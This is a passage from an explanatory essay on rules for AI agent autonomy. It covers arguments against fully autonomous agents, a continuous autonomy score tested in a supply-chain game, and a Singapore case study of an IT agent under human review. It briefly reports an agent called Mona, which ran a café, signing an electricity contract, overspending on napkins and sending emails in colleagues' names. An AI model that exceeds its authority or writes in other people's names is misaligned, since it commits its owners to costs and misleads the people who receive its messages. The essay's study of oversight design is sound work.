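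Their best argument is about mistakes that nobody can undo. In 1980, American warning systems wrongly indicated that thousands of Soviet missiles were coming, and people prevented a disaster by checking other sources. A system that doesn't allow for such a check has to be right every time. Most of the benefits of agents also don't require the highest level of autonomy. Mona, for example, can run a café with a fixed set of tools and a spending limit.

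Tomašev and colleagues are more optimistic about delegation but share some of this caution. They write that people would have to trust fully autonomous agents with moral decisions, and may never choose to do so.

One objection is that a ban on the highest level would not prevent most everyday harm. Mona was probably below that level, because it chose among tools that Andon Labs had provided and asked for new ones when necessary. The ban would therefore have allowed the electricity contract, the sketch and the false names. Another objection is that a company can satisfy the ban by adding a person who approves everything.

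The levels may also be too coarse. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, 2026) criticises existing scales, including this one, for sorting systems into a few classes by subjective judgment. It proposes a continuous score for each task, based on how much the user delegates to the agent, how much the agent consults the user and how far the two work together. It also separates autonomy from authority. For example, an agent may have authority to sign contracts but still ask about each one.

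They tested the score in a simulation of the beer distribution game, a classic exercise in which companies along a supply chain order stock from one another. The overall link between autonomy and costs was weak. More autonomy helped companies near the producer and harmed those near the customer. This was a simulated game about costs, so the results do not count against the argument about safety. They suggest that the right amount of autonomy depends on where a business is in the supply chain, and a café is at the customer's end.

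The case against the highest level is strong for weapons and power stations, where one mistake may be disastrous, but it is little help to a company deciding what Mona may sign.

### How far anyone has tested these rules

The researchers' proposals are still mostly designs:

- Armesto and Kolb report no experiment. They are also executives of a company that develops related products.
- Arora and colleagues consulted two experienced practitioners and worked through two examples, but have not tried the documents on a real project.
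- Shajari ran software tests in a trading scenario with a simulated broker. They show that the program can reject outdated permissions, not that it prevents harm in other fields.

A case study in Singapore's framework is the closest thing to evidence from actual use. Dayos, a business software company, put an agent in charge of its own IT requests. Dayos first rated each type of request by how serious a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it and whether a human could realistically check the agent's work. The agent now handles 60 percent of requests alone, including password resets, and a reviewer examines a sample every two weeks. Another 30 percent need an engineer's approval. The agent does not handle the remaining 10 percent, which include security changes.

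According to IMDA, the change took 45 days and saved Dayos $121,000 a year in licence fees. The case study does not report how many mistakes the agent made, how many the reviewers found or whether the engineers ever refused. The work also took place inside one company, where a colleague who gets the wrong password can ask again. An electricity supplier may hold the café to its contract.

Andon Labs could run a better test with records it already has. It could apply each proposed rule to everything Mona did, then count the costly mistakes the rule would have stopped and the harmless acts it would have sent to a human. Armesto and Kolb suggest measures of both kinds, along with the seconds of human time spent on each authorised act.

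Even the few public incidents would be enough to show how the rules differ. A limit on the length of contracts would have stopped the electricity contract, and a running total would have stopped the napkins. Neither would have stopped the two emails in colleagues' names, because sending an email costs nothing and commits the café to nothing. Andon Labs would have needed a rule about whom the agent may write to, and in whose name, to stop those.
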